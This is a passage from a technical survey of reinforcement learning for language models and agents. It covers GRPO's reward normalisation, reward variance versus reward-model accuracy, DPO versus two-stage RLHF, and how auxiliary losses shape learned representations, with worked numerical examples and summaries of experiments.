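| GRPO | subtracts the group average, divides by the standard deviation | no effect | no effect |

Doubling all rewards has the same effect on the penalised optimum as halving β. GRPO ignores the scale of the rewards, so it cannot be optimising the same objective. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) derives GRPO's stationary policies and shows that they differ from the RLHF optimum. With two responses per group, the advantages are always 1 and −1 when the rewards differ, so rewards of 0.51 and 0.49 have the same effect as rewards of 1 and 0. Not dividing by the group's standard deviation restores RLHF's reward term, but GRPO's usual penalty also behaves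 differently from RLHF's and would need changing.

### Dividing by the standard deviation

When a checker marks each answer as right (1) or wrong (0), the standard deviation of the rewards is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate on the prompt. Dividing the rewards by it gives more weight to prompts that the model almost always or almost never gets right. For a single prompt, this changes only the size of the step. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update that helps with one can hurt another, and the weighting affects which prompts improve at the expense of others.

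Suppose the model solves prompt A half the time and prompt B 5% of the time. With very large groups, the division gives A a weight of 2 and B a weight of 4.6. An update that raises A's success rate by 2 percentage points and lowers B's by 1 improves the average success rate, but the weighted change is 2 × 2 − 4.6 × 1 = −0.6, so training moves in the opposite direction.

The result also depends on group size. In a group of eight with at least one right and one wrong answer, the standard deviation is at least 0.33, whereas the exact value for B is 0.22. B's weight relative to A's therefore falls from 2.3 with very large groups to about 1.3 with groups of eight, and the same update then counts as an improvement.

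A policy that solves every prompt is optimal with or without the division. The division changes only how imperfect policies rank against each other, as in the earlier example of two states that share an action.

Bay and Yearick estimated the size of this effect from recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems. Very easy and very hard problems supplied 24.7% of the training signal with the division, compared with 13.9% without it. The effect on the final model is less clear. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) reports an experiment on grade-school maths with a 1-billion-parameter model. After 80 steps, accuracy was 52.6% with standard GRPO, and 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs that omitted the division and also used a different length normalisation. The difference was about as large as the variation between runs, and training was far from finished.

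Dividing by the standard deviation can have a larger effect when a response's reward depends on the other responses in its group. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) calculates where training should settle when the reward includes a bonus for diversity. The division moved that point by up to 0.19 on a probability scale, and trained models with 9 billion parameters ended within 0.01 of the prediction.

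Some software divides by the standard deviation of all rewards in the batch. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) compares this option with the usual per-prompt division. Dividing by the batch's standard deviation makes the advantages depend on prompt-level shifts again, even if the software first subtracts each group's average. Suppose a batch has two prompts with two responses each, and both pairs have rewards of 0 and 1. The standard deviation of the batch is 0.5. Adding 10 to both rewards for the second prompt raises it to about 5, which makes every advantage in the batch about ten times smaller.

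### Accurate reward models can teach slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, so any change that preserves this order leaves accuracy the same. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a change can slow training by an arbitrarily large factor.

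Training speed depends on the reward variance, which measures how much the rewards differ among responses the current policy is likely to write. It equals half the average squared difference between the rewards of two sampled responses. Reward variance is different from the noise in gradient estimates that baselines reduce. Adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the accuracy nor the reward variance.

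Their first theorem gives a lower bound on training time. For any given increase in the expected reward, the time needed is at least proportional to

(average reward variance under the starting policy)^(−1/3).

Reducing the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes this bound ten times larger. The bound applies to any reward used to measure progress, including the true reward that the reward model is meant to approximate. It also depends on the size of the desired increase, the strength of the penalty, the maximum response length and the network. The theorem assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps, so a flat objective causes the slowness, not sampling noise.

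Earlier work had shown that low reward variance makes the gradient small at the start of training, but the gradient might still have grown quickly after that. Razin and colleagues ruled this out by showing that the higher derivatives of the objective are small too.

Part of this is due to scale. Without a penalty, multiplying all rewards by 0.1 makes training ten times slower, and a learning rate ten times higher would undo the change. The bound grows by a factor of only 4.6 in this case, so it can understate the slowdown. To separate the effect from scale, the experiments put all reward models on a common scale.

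The second theorem compares two reward models for a policy with a separate parameter for every response. For any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which training takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a given amount. It gives almost the same reward to all the responses the policy is likely to generate, while still ranking them correctly. There is also a reward model with an accuracy of at most 2/N, where N is the number of possible responses, with which training is much faster. It achieves the same increase in a time proportional to 1/p, where p is the starting probability of one particular good response.

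The inaccurate model gives that response a much higher reward than any other. It can rank that response correctly against the other N − 1 responses and get every other pair wrong. The correctly ranked pairs are 2/N of all pairs, so with 1,000 possible responses the accuracy would be 0.2%. The policy still improves quickly because the reward model strongly favors a good response.

The best reward model also depends on the starting policy. In the paper's third theorem, one reward model picks out good response A and another picks out good response B. A policy that starts out almost never writing B learns quickly from the first reward model and arbitrarily slowly from the second. The reverse holds for a policy that starts out almost never writing A.

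### Experiments on reward variance

Razin and colleagues then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia language model. Because human judgements are expensive, they used an existing high-quality reward model as the true reward. They trained five reward models on its preferences, using different mixtures of responses from the starting policy and a public dataset. They made a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the true rewards while keeping the ranking. The table shows three of the five trained models, along with the true reward and the sixth model, which are both perfectly accurate.

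| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learned from the policy's responses only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from an equal mixture | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the dataset's responses only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with smaller gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

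Each policy training run used RLOO for six epochs, with three runs per reward. The true reward rose much more slowly under the version with smaller gaps than under less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself.

After one epoch, the increase in the true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which was designed to have perfect accuracy but low variance, so the negative correlation does not mean that accuracy is generally harmful.

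With the learned reward models, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell as the policy exploited the models' errors. Accuracy therefore matters more in longer runs, while high variance is more useful when training stops early.

A second experiment used four publicly available reward models with up to 8 billion parameters to train several smaller language models. Which reward model raised the true reward the most depended on the language model being trained. One reward model, with 2 billion parameters, had the highest reward variance for every starting policy and produced the largest increases in its own reward, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest increases in the true reward.

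### Rankings and the penalty

Without a KL penalty, any change to the rewards that preserves the ranking of responses also preserves the optimum, provided the policy can give the top-ranked response to every prompt. Squaring the rewards changed the best route in the earlier example because rewards were added up along each route, but here each response gets a single reward.

With a penalty, the optimal policy also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Suppose the starting model gives two responses equal probability and β = 1. If their rewards differ by 2, the optimal policy chooses the better one with probability σ(2) = 0.88. If they differ by only 0.2, the probability is σ(0.2) = 0.55. A reward with smaller gaps can therefore slow training and move the penalised optimum closer to the starting model. Shifting the rewards of all responses to a prompt by the same amount has neither effect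 under the exact objective, which is why equivalence in Wu and colleagues' sense is much stricter than agreement on the ranking.

### Why DPO and two-stage training differ

DPO and two-stage RLHF use the same comparisons and can have the same optimum. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that fitting a reward model and then finding its best policy gives the same result as fitting the policy directly, provided every available reward model corresponds to a policy and every policy to a reward model. The proof also assumes exact optimisation and, when there is a penalty for moving away from a starting model, that the policy class contains the required optimum.

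In practice, two-stage training often does better. To find out why, Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models to summarise forum posts. For both methods, they used the DPO update with the same starting model, comparisons and settings. In the online version, they sampled 25 summaries per prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained on the best and the worst. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher. The online version also improved a policy already trained with ordinary DPO, without new human judgements.

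New summaries cannot add information about human preferences, because the reward model that labels them learned from the same comparisons. The matched settings also make a different optimiser or a different penalty less likely as an explanation. Nearly tripling the number of prompts made almost no difference, which is evidence against the idea that extra samples help by making optimisation easier. The advantage also remained when the comparisons came from a narrower source.

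The best-supported explanation is that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to check that a path reaches the goal without crossing a wall, while a policy has to choose the right turn at every junction. If networks learn simpler functions from less data, the comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Reinforcement learning then narrows the search to policies that are optimal for a simple reward.

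If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested two such cases. With summaries of only two words, the online version gained about 1 percentage point. In the other test, the reward counted words that also appeared, in the same order, in a human-written summary, so judging exactly would require knowing that summary. There the online version gained nothing. Both results fit the prediction, though the tests also changed the task in other ways.

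Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, analysed what happens when the models cannot represent what they need, assuming unlimited data and exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy can represent the optimum | equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | two-stage training at least as good | either can be better |

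When the policy is too limited, two-stage training still finds the best policy available, because it optimises the penalised reward directly. DPO finds the policy that best fits the comparisons, which may be different. When only the reward model is too limited, its errors affect two-stage training but not DPO. If both are limited but the policy and reward classes match, the methods are equal again.

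Shi and colleagues confirmed the two one-sided cases using a language model with 774 million parameters and three runs per setting. Two-stage training did better than online DPO when they froze the first half of the policy's layers. Online DPO did better when they trained only the last part of the reward model.

With limited data, the methods can give different results even when both models can represent what they need. A reward model only has to score the finished response, but a policy has to choose the first token, whose value depends on all the ways the response might continue. A reward that depends on a few features can therefore require a policy that depends on many. For two-token responses, Shi and colleagues constructed a reward that depends on k of the d features of the first token. With n comparisons, the error of the best reward estimator shrinks in proportion to k log(d)/n, while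 DPO's error cannot shrink faster than d/n. With d = 1,000 and k = 10, k log(d)/n is about 14 times smaller than d/n, ignoring constants.

That estimator takes a lot of computation, and the bound for a practical one shrinks more slowly, in proportion to the square root of k log(d)/n. The experiments on real comparisons were consistent with the theory. With between 1,000 and 9,000 training examples, a separate reward model predicted preferences better than the reward implied by a DPO policy, and its advantage was larger with less data. In the summarisation experiments, by contrast, the gap stayed roughly constant as the dataset grew. Swamy and colleagues expect it to vanish with unlimited data, but their full dataset was too small to show this.

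## How auxiliary losses change a policy without changing the reward

An auxiliary loss trains the network to predict something extra, such as the next observation, alongside its main task. Unlike the changes described so far, it doesn't alter the reward or the way the learner processes it. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) describes auxiliary tasks as simultaneous predictions that indirectly shape the representation, the features the network computes from its input. Since the policy depends on those features, the extra task can change what the agent does.

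### The combined loss

The network has three parts. Shared layers with weights θ turn an input into features. A main head with weights w turns the features into values or action probabilities, and an auxiliary head with weights u turns the same features into the extra prediction. Training minimises

L(θ, w, u) = L_main(θ, w) + λ L_aux(θ, u),

where λ sets the importance of the auxiliary task. (This λ has nothing to do with the one in generalised advantage estimation.)

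*Relative Entropy Pathwise Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a typical auxiliary loss. The main head outputs a Q-value, and the auxiliary head predicts the features of the next observation and action from the current ones. The auxiliary loss was crucial for learning in some environments and harmful in others.

One gradient step with learning rate α makes these changes:

- w changes by −α ∇_w L_main
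- u changes by −αλ ∇_u L_aux
- θ changes by −α (∇_θ L_main + λ ∇_θ L_aux)

The auxiliary loss does not depend on the main head's weights, so their first update is the same with or without it. But the shared weights change differently, so the main head receives different features and produces different outputs. From the second step on, the gradients of the main loss differ too. If the network controls an agent, the different outputs also lead to different actions and different training data.

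Write g for the main gradient and h for the auxiliary gradient, both with respect to the shared weights. For a small step, the change in θ alters the main loss by about

−α (‖g‖² + λ g·h).

The auxiliary task speeds up progress on the main task when g·h is positive and slows it down when g·h is negative. In the negative case, the step increases the main loss if λ is large enough.

If a programmer blocks the auxiliary gradient before it reaches the shared layers, the main part of the network gets the same updates it would get without the auxiliary head, unless the software mixes the gradients in some other way, for example by clipping their combined norm. Such a head can show what information the features contain, but it can't improve them.

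### A gamble with one shared feature

In an illustrative example, an agent sees two independent numbers, x1 and x2, each with mean zero and variance 1. It can accept a gamble that pays x1, or decline and get nothing. The main target is x1, the value of accepting, and the auxiliary target is k·x2, which doesn't affect the payoff.

The network has a single shared feature, f = a·x1 + b·x2. The main head predicts w·f and the auxiliary head predicts u·f. The expected squared errors are

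- L_main = (1 − wa)² + (wb)²
- L_aux = (ua)² + (k − ub)²

Let a and b start at 0.5 and both heads at 1, with k = 2 and a learning rate of 0.1. The main loss is 0.5. The main gradient with respect to a and b is (−1, 1), so the main task increases the weight on x1 and reduces the weight on x2. The auxiliary gradient is (1, −3), so the auxiliary task does the opposite. The gradient for w is zero, so w stays at 1.

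| λ | λk² | Main loss after one step | Main loss at the minimum of the combined loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.39 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.43 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.74 | 1 |

In the row for λ = 0.3, the main loss first falls from 0.5 to 0.43, but at the minimum of the combined loss, the main loss is 1, no better than predicting zero for every input. Early progress on the main task is therefore no evidence that the combined loss has a good minimum.

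### Why an unchanged reward is not enough

Auxiliary losses leave the reward unchanged, so the MDP's optimal policy stays the same. In the gamble, that policy is to accept exactly when x1 is positive, whatever λ is. People sometimes defend auxiliary losses on these grounds.

But training searches for a minimiser of the combined loss, which depends on λ and k as well as on the reward. The first section wrote the learned policy as Train(reward, initial parameters, data, budget), and an auxiliary loss changes the function Train itself.

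To find the minimum in the gamble, note that the heads can rescale the feature, so only the proportions of x1 and x2 matter. We can write f = c·x1 + s·x2 with c² + s² = 1. The best heads are then w = c and u = ks. They leave a main loss of s² and an auxiliary loss of k²c², so the combined loss is

s² + λk²c² = λk² + (1 − λk²) s².

If λk² is below 1, the loss is lowest at s = 0, where the feature is x1 and the agent can act optimally. If λk² is above 1, the loss is lowest at s² = 1, where the feature is x2. The best main prediction is then zero for every input, so the agent has no basis for choosing. If x1 has a normal distribution, the agent's average payoff falls from about 0.40 to 0. At λk² = 1, all proportions of x1 and x2 give the same loss.

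The threshold also depends on units. If x2 is a distance and the programmer switches the auxiliary target from metres to centimetres, k becomes 100 times larger and λk² becomes 10,000 times larger. The switch adds no information, but it can change which feature the network learns unless the programmer adjusts λ.

### When the minimum is safe

If some setting of the weights minimises both the main loss and the auxiliary loss, then every setting that minimises the combined loss also minimises both. The combined loss is the main loss plus λ times the auxiliary loss, so for any positive λ it can't fall below the lowest main loss plus λ times the lowest auxiliary loss. A setting that minimises both losses reaches this bound, so every minimiser of the combined loss must reach it too, which is possible only if it minimises both losses.

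In practice, this is a condition on capacity. With two shared features, the network in the gamble can use one for x1 and the other for x2, which brings both losses to zero. At that minimum, no value of λ harms the policy.

The auxiliary task still changes the path training takes to the main target. Suppose the second feature starts as 0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 and has zero weight in both heads, with everything else as before. After one step, the main loss is 0.245 without the auxiliary task and 0.625 with λ = 1. The run with the auxiliary task has moved away from the main target, though it could still get there eventually, so stopping early would give a worse policy.

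Without enough capacity, a particular λ may still be safe, as the gamble shows when λk² is below 1. This clear threshold exists only because x1 and x2 are unrelated. Suppose the auxiliary target is instead k(0.6·x1 + 0.8·x2), so that it partly depends on the payoff. With one feature, the main loss at the minimum is:

| λk² | Unrelated auxiliary target | Partly related auxiliary target |
| --- | --- | --- |
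| 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 1 | anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.2 |
| Very large | 1 | 0.64 |

The related task makes the feature somewhat worse for the main task at any positive weight, because adding a little x2 to the feature always reduces the auxiliary loss. But it never makes the feature useless, since even a network trained only on the related task would learn something about x1.

Auxiliary losses can help even when a network has limited capacity. *Predictive Auxiliary Objectives in Deep RL Mimic Learning in the Brain* found that prediction improved and stabilised learning, particularly in networks with limited resources. An auxiliary task can train features that the main task needs but rarely provides a signal for. Echchahed and Castro note that a representation with too much information can slow learning, while one with too little prevents the agent from reaching the optimal policy.

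Even when one network can minimize both losses, minimizing them together guarantees only that the main loss is as low as possible on the training data. Several networks may fit these data equally well but act differently on new inputs, and the auxiliary loss can affect which of them training finds.

### Features for many value functions

In *A Geometric Perspective on Optimal Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Bellemare, Dabney and colleagues asked which features are best when there are fewer features (d) than states (n). In their analysis, a network may assign any d numbers to each state. A linear head then estimates a value function from these numbers, and the error weights every state equally.

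If the agent needs only one value function, that function can serve as its only feature. Bellemare and colleagues find this unsatisfactory because they think a good representation should serve a broader goal, such as learning to act well or transferring to new problems.

They proved that if training minimises the average error over a set of tasks, the best d features span the top d principal components of the tasks. The first principal component is the direction that accounts for the most of the tasks' squared size, the second accounts for the most of what remains, and so on. The gamble follows the same rule with d = 1. The main target has size 1 and the auxiliary target has weighted size λk², so the larger one gets the single feature. With hundreds of auxiliary tasks, the value function the agent needs could likewise have too little weight to get a feature.

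Their preferred measure of a representation is its largest error over the value functions of all policies. Finding this error only requires checking a smaller set, which they call adversarial value functions. Each maximises a weighted sum of the state values, where some weights may be negative. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are about a million deterministic policies but at most 1,024 adversarial value functions. Finding even one of them can be computationally intractable, so the result doesn't give a practical way to compute the best features.

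It does lead to a statement about policies. Suppose an agent uses the best features under this measure and repeatedly estimates the value of its current policy and then improves the policy. In the long run, the squared distance between the optimal values and the values of the agent's policies is at most

C × (the largest squared error of the features),

where C depends on the MDP. The algorithm is least-squares policy iteration, and the bound assumes that it samples states uniformly. Bellemare and colleagues note that features fitted to a single value function have no such guarantee. Such features may be unable to represent the value of the next policy.

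This bound comes closer to a guarantee about the learned policy than the other theoretical results discussed here. But it assumes that the best features are already known and stay fixed. Gradient descent on a combined loss may not find them, and the bound does not compare the agent with one trained without an auxiliary task.

### Where training drives the features

*On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics* (Lyle and Rowland, 2021) studies how features change during training under a fixed policy. A matrix P gives the probability of moving from each state to each other state.

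The results use the eigenvectors of P. An eigenvector assigns each state a number so that the average number at the next step is the current number times a constant, called the eigenvalue. Suppose a world has two rooms and the agent stays in its current room with probability 0.95 at each step. Assigning 1 to both rooms gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. Assigning 1 to one room and −1 to the other gives an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. When the eigenvalue is close to 1, the number assigned to the agent's current state tends to change slowly as the agent moves.

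In one version of their model, many heads predict the same value function from shared features, each starting from different random weights. The proof assumes infinitely many heads whose weights never change, infinitely small training steps, exact averages instead of samples, and equal weight on every state. Let M_t be the matrix of features at time t, with a row for each state. If there are no rewards, then

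M_t = exp(−t(I − γP)) M_0.

The part of a feature that lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ shrinks at a rate of 1 − γμ. With γ = 0.99, the part with eigenvalue 1 keeps about 90% of its size after 10 units of time. The part with eigenvalue 0.9 keeps 34%, and the part with eigenvalue 0 keeps less than 0.01%. All features shrink towards zero, but their directions increasingly match the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

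With rewards and suitably scaled initial weights, every feature in this model approaches a multiple of the value function and loses other information about the environment as training continues. The stopping time therefore affects which other value functions the features can represent.

Lyle and Rowland instead give each head its own random reward function and train the head to predict the resulting values. The features then approach a limit that does not collapse to zero, even if the real task has no rewards. The structure of this limit gives the features that are best on average for a reward function drawn at random with no preferred direction. These features may not be the best for the agent's actual reward function.

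More varied auxiliary tasks do not always produce more varied features. If half the heads use a discount factor of 0.9 and half use 0.99, the features change as if every head used 0.945. Likewise, heads that predict the values of different policies have the same effect as heads that predict the value of an average policy. Lyle and Rowland point out that initializing the heads for different tasks in separate subspaces avoids this averaging.

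The assumption that the heads stay fixed matters. When Lyle and Rowland also trained the heads in a small grid world, one feature first resembled a slowly varying eigenvector, as the theory suggests, but later converged to the eigenvector with the most negative eigenvalue, whose entries vary sharply between neighbouring states.

### Self-prediction without a reward

In self-prediction, the network predicts its own features at the next step. It can make every prediction correct by giving all states the same features, but those features would be useless.

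Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022) explained in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning* why training can avoid this outcome. They assumed a predictor that is always the best one for the current features and a stop-gradient, which treats the next state's features as a fixed target when computing the gradient. Under these assumptions, with infinitely small steps, the lengths of the feature vectors and the angles between them never change, so features that start out different cannot become identical. In simulations with ordinary step sizes, the features partly collapsed.

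The useless solution is therefore a minimum of the loss, but idealised training never reaches it from a reasonable start. Here too, the minimum alone does not determine the result of training.

To describe what the features do learn, Tang and colleagues added three assumptions. All states count equally, the features start out perpendicular with length 1, and P is symmetric, so a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse. Training then never reduces the quantity

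trace[(MᵀPM)ᵀ(MᵀPM)],

where M is again the matrix of features. This quantity is largest when the d features span the d eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are furthest from zero.

Training is not guaranteed to get that far. In one of the paper's examples, an agent switches between two states with probability 0.9. The constant eigenvector has eigenvalue 1, and the eigenvector with opposite signs in the two states has eigenvalue −0.8. With a single feature, the trace is 1 at the first eigenvector and 0.64 at the second. To get from the second to the first, the feature would have to pass through a point where the trace is 0, which the theorem rules out. A feature that starts near the second eigenvector therefore stays near it. (According to the paper's discussion, the feature settles at a point with zero trace, but that contradicts the theorem.) If both states have the same value, this feature cannot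 represent the value at all, so whether self-prediction is useful here depends on the initial weights.

When P is not symmetric, training can reduce the trace. Tang and colleagues proposed adding a second set of features that predicts backwards in time. This gives a similar guarantee if the columns of P also sum to 1, which is a weaker condition than symmetry.

*R2R2* (2026), a more recent paper on self-prediction, points out that a transition matrix always has an eigenvalue of 1, with the constant function as an eigenvector. A network that learned the top eigenvectors exactly would therefore use one of its d dimensions for a feature that cannot distinguish between states.

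### Self-prediction alongside the main loss

These results on self-prediction involve no reward. In *When does Self-Prediction help?*, Voelcker, Kastner and colleagues (2024) added temporal-difference learning as the main loss. They assumed a fixed policy, linear features and heads, equal weight on all states, and an auxiliary predictor that adapts instantly. They also assumed that the reward is a combination of at most d eigenvectors of P, where d is the number of features.

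Under these assumptions, the combined loss has a stationary point (where the gradient is zero) at which the value estimates are exact. The value function is a combination of the same eigenvectors as the reward, so features that span these eigenvectors can represent it exactly, and the main gradient is zero. Each eigenvector's average value at the next step is a multiple of its current value, so a linear predictor can also predict the average next features exactly. The auxiliary gradient is therefore zero too, and the point is stationary for every λ.

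Training may still move away from a stationary point. If all eigenvalues are positive, self-prediction alone is unstable at any set of d eigenvectors other than the top d. The main loss favours the eigenvectors that matter for the reward, which may not be the top d. Voelcker and colleagues leave open which effect is stronger in the combined loss. The same issue arises in the gamble, where f = x1 is stationary for every λ but is a minimum only when λk² is at most 1.

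The paper is more negative about reconstruction, in which the auxiliary head predicts the next observation. On its own, linear reconstruction learns the top d left singular vectors of P, which equal the top eigenvectors if P is symmetric but usually differ otherwise. The paper concludes that if the eigenvectors that make up the reward lie outside the span of these singular vectors, the combined loss has no stationary point with exact value estimates.

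That conclusion is slightly too strong because the proof omits other sets of d singular vectors, which are also stationary for reconstruction, though only as saddle points. Adding the main loss can turn such a saddle point into a minimum, as happens in the gamble when λk² is below 1. The argument holds if the value function lies outside the span of every set of d left singular vectors, as is usual when P is not symmetric.

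Voelcker and colleagues also analyse distractions, such as clouds drifting behind a fast-moving ball. If the two processes are independent, each eigenvalue of the combined process is the product of one eigenvalue from each. Suppose the ball has eigenvalues 1 and 0.5, and the clouds have 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9. The four largest products are then 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9, so a network that learned only the top eigenvectors would describe only the clouds with its first four features and would need a fifth to capture the ball.

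Voelcker and colleagues prove an invariance theorem. If a designer recodes the observations with an invertible linear map, every stationary point of self-prediction has a counterpart that gives each state the same features as before. The same is true of temporal-difference learning but not of reconstruction. Making one pixel's values 10 times larger, for example, makes its squared reconstruction errors 100 times larger, so that pixel has more influence on what the network learns. As with reward shaping, the theorem does not cover the path training takes. Voelcker and colleagues note that recoding can change training with finite steps, and in their neural network experiments, a random recoding strongly affected every method.

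In many practical systems, the predictor also receives the action the agent took. According to *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal et al., 2024), self-prediction with and without actions corresponds to fitting modified versions of the value, Q-value and advantage functions. The paper uses the mismatch between these and the true functions to explain why neither version of self-prediction is consistently better.

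### What a counterpart to the shaping theorem would need

The shaping theorem holds for every MDP and makes no assumptions about the learner. No equally general theorem can exist for auxiliary losses that affect the shared layers. In the gamble with one feature, an auxiliary loss with any positive weight λ does harm if k is greater than 1/√λ, so keeping λ small is not enough to prevent harm. A useful theorem would have to account for the network's capacity, the relation between the two tasks and the length of training, and show that the learned policy is about as good as the one the same training would produce without the auxiliary loss.

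Existing results on how features change during training assume a fixed policy. A learning agent changes its policy, which changes P and its eigenvectors or eigenvalues. In the two-room world, suppose the agent learns to switch rooms often, so its probability of staying falls from 0.95 to 0.2. The eigenvalue of the feature that distinguishes the rooms then falls from 0.9 to −0.6. In Lyle and Rowland's model, this feature would persist under the old policy but fade quickly under the new one.

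A theorem would also have to connect errors in value estimates to the policy. If every estimated Q-value is within ε of the optimal one, a greedy agent loses at most 2ε at each step, or 2ε/(1 − γ) in total. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the total loss could be as high as 20. The results above mostly concern squared errors summed or averaged over states. The average error can be small even if the error is large in a state that matters. However, even a large error does no harm if it leaves the ranking of the actions unchanged.

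Turning off the auxiliary loss late in training restores the original minimum, but the network still starts from the features it has learned and may not reach that minimum in the training that remains. Suppose a large λ has taught the network in the gamble to use x2, so that b = 1 while a and w are 0.001. When λ drops to zero, the main gradient is tiny, because the feature contains almost no x1 and the main head gives it almost no weight. With a learning rate of 0.1, the main loss takes roughly 50 steps to fall from 1 to 0.9. A network that started at a = b = 0.5 and w = 1 without the auxiliary loss would reach a main loss of 0.32 after one step.

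## What experiments with auxiliary losses show

Most experiments train agents with and without an auxiliary loss and compare their scores after a fixed number of steps. A higher score may mean only that the agent learned faster, or it may mean that the agent would also end with a better policy. Telling these apart requires training until both learning curves level off, but many experiments stop earlier. Scores also can't show whether two agents with the same return behave the same way.

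### UNREAL

The best-known early experiment is now ten years old. Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks*, started from A3C, an actor-critic method that runs many copies of an agent in parallel. Their new agent, UNREAL, had three additions that shared layers with the policy:

- Pixel control: for each cell in a grid over the image, the network learns which actions would change the pixels most. The agent never follows these actions.
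- Reward prediction: the network looks at three recent frames and predicts whether the next reward will be positive, negative or zero. Half of the training examples contain a reward, although rewards are rare in the game.
- Value replay: the critic trains again on recent experience.

UNREAL was tested on 13 levels of Labyrinth, a first-person 3D game, with 50 random hyperparameter settings per level, and the plots show the average of the best three runs. A3C's mean score was 54% of an expert human's, and UNREAL's was 87%. The medians were 45% for A3C and 92% for UNREAL. On average, UNREAL matched A3C's best score in about a tenth as many steps. It also beat A3C on 57 Atari games.

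This is strong evidence of faster learning. UNREAL's policies were also better when training stopped, but that comparison used only the best three of 50 runs, so it is weak evidence about a typical run. Jaderberg and colleagues also plotted the final scores of all 50 settings, and UNREAL was less sensitive to the choice of setting. On one of the levels, A3C never learned at all, so the agent succeeded there only with UNREAL's additions. Part of the improvement came from value replay, which is extra training on the main task rather than a new prediction task.

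A smaller experiment on three maze levels shows why the stopping time matters. Jaderberg and colleagues trained A3C with an added loss for reconstructing the input image and retuned the hyperparameters. The agent learned faster at first but ended with lower scores than plain A3C, so stopping the experiment early would have made reconstruction look helpful. Predicting how the pixels would change worked better than reconstruction, and learning to control the changes worked best.

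They suggest that reconstruction made the network focus too much on irrelevant parts of the image. Labyrinth's walls often shimmer and pulse, while rewarding objects are rarely in view. This explanation fits the earlier example of a ball in front of drifting clouds, but the experiment did not test it directly because it did not vary the amount of distraction.

### CURL and the effect of cropping

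Later work concentrated on learning from images with less data. Srinivas, Laskin and Abbeel (2020), in *CURL*, used a contrastive loss, which trains a network to recognise two altered versions of the same observation. CURL takes two random crops of each observation, 84 pixels wide, from an image 100 pixels wide. The network turns one crop into features q and the other into features k₊. The loss is

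−log [exp(sim(q, k₊)) / Σ exp(sim(q, k))],

where sim is a learned measure of similarity and the sum includes crops of other observations in the batch. The loss is low when q is much more similar to its own partner than to the others.

Srinivas and colleagues tested CURL on six simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with ten runs per task and a maximum score of 1,000. After 100,000 steps, CURL's median score was 1.9 times that of Dreamer, a leading method that learns a model of its environment. After 500,000 steps, CURL averaged 846 across the six tasks, while soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm it builds on, averaged 216 when trained on images without cropping or the contrastive loss.

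The comparison with SAC tests two changes at once, because CURL adds a contrastive loss and also trains the policy and critic on cropped images. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (2020) introduced RAD, which keeps the altered images and drops the contrastive loss. *Learning Representations for Pixel-based Control* (2021) reported that cropping was by far the most effective of RAD's alterations. A similar method, DrQ, averages Q-values over two altered versions of each image. Srinivas and colleagues acknowledged that both methods beat CURL's published scores but did not accept that this made CURL irrelevant.

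They had some evidence for their view. When they used crops only for the contrastive loss and gave the policy and critic uncropped images, scores were still 2.0 times those of SAC on average, with a median ratio of 1.7. The contrastive loss can therefore help when the policy and critic train on uncropped images, but this result doesn't show whether it adds much when they train on crops.

Li, Shang and colleagues (2022), in *Does Self-supervised Learning Really Improve Reinforcement Learning from Pixels?*, examined it with the same six tasks, 100,000 steps and ten runs per method. They gave the learners the same crops and varied the auxiliary loss. For each task, they reported the average of the middle half of the runs. Averaging those figures over the six tasks gives:

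| Method | Auxiliary loss | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SAC, uncropped images | none | 160 |
| SAC, cropped images | none | 513 |
| CURL | contrastive | 524 |
| DINO | matches two crops without comparing them with other images | 638 |
| RAD | none | 666 |
| DrQ | none | 690 |

Cropping raised the average by 353 points, and CURL's loss added only 11 more. CURL did better than cropping alone on three tasks and worse on the other three. Of the 19 auxiliary losses that Li and colleagues tested, 11 did not improve on cropping alone. DINO's loss helped, but RAD and DrQ, which use carefully chosen image changes and no auxiliary loss, scored higher.

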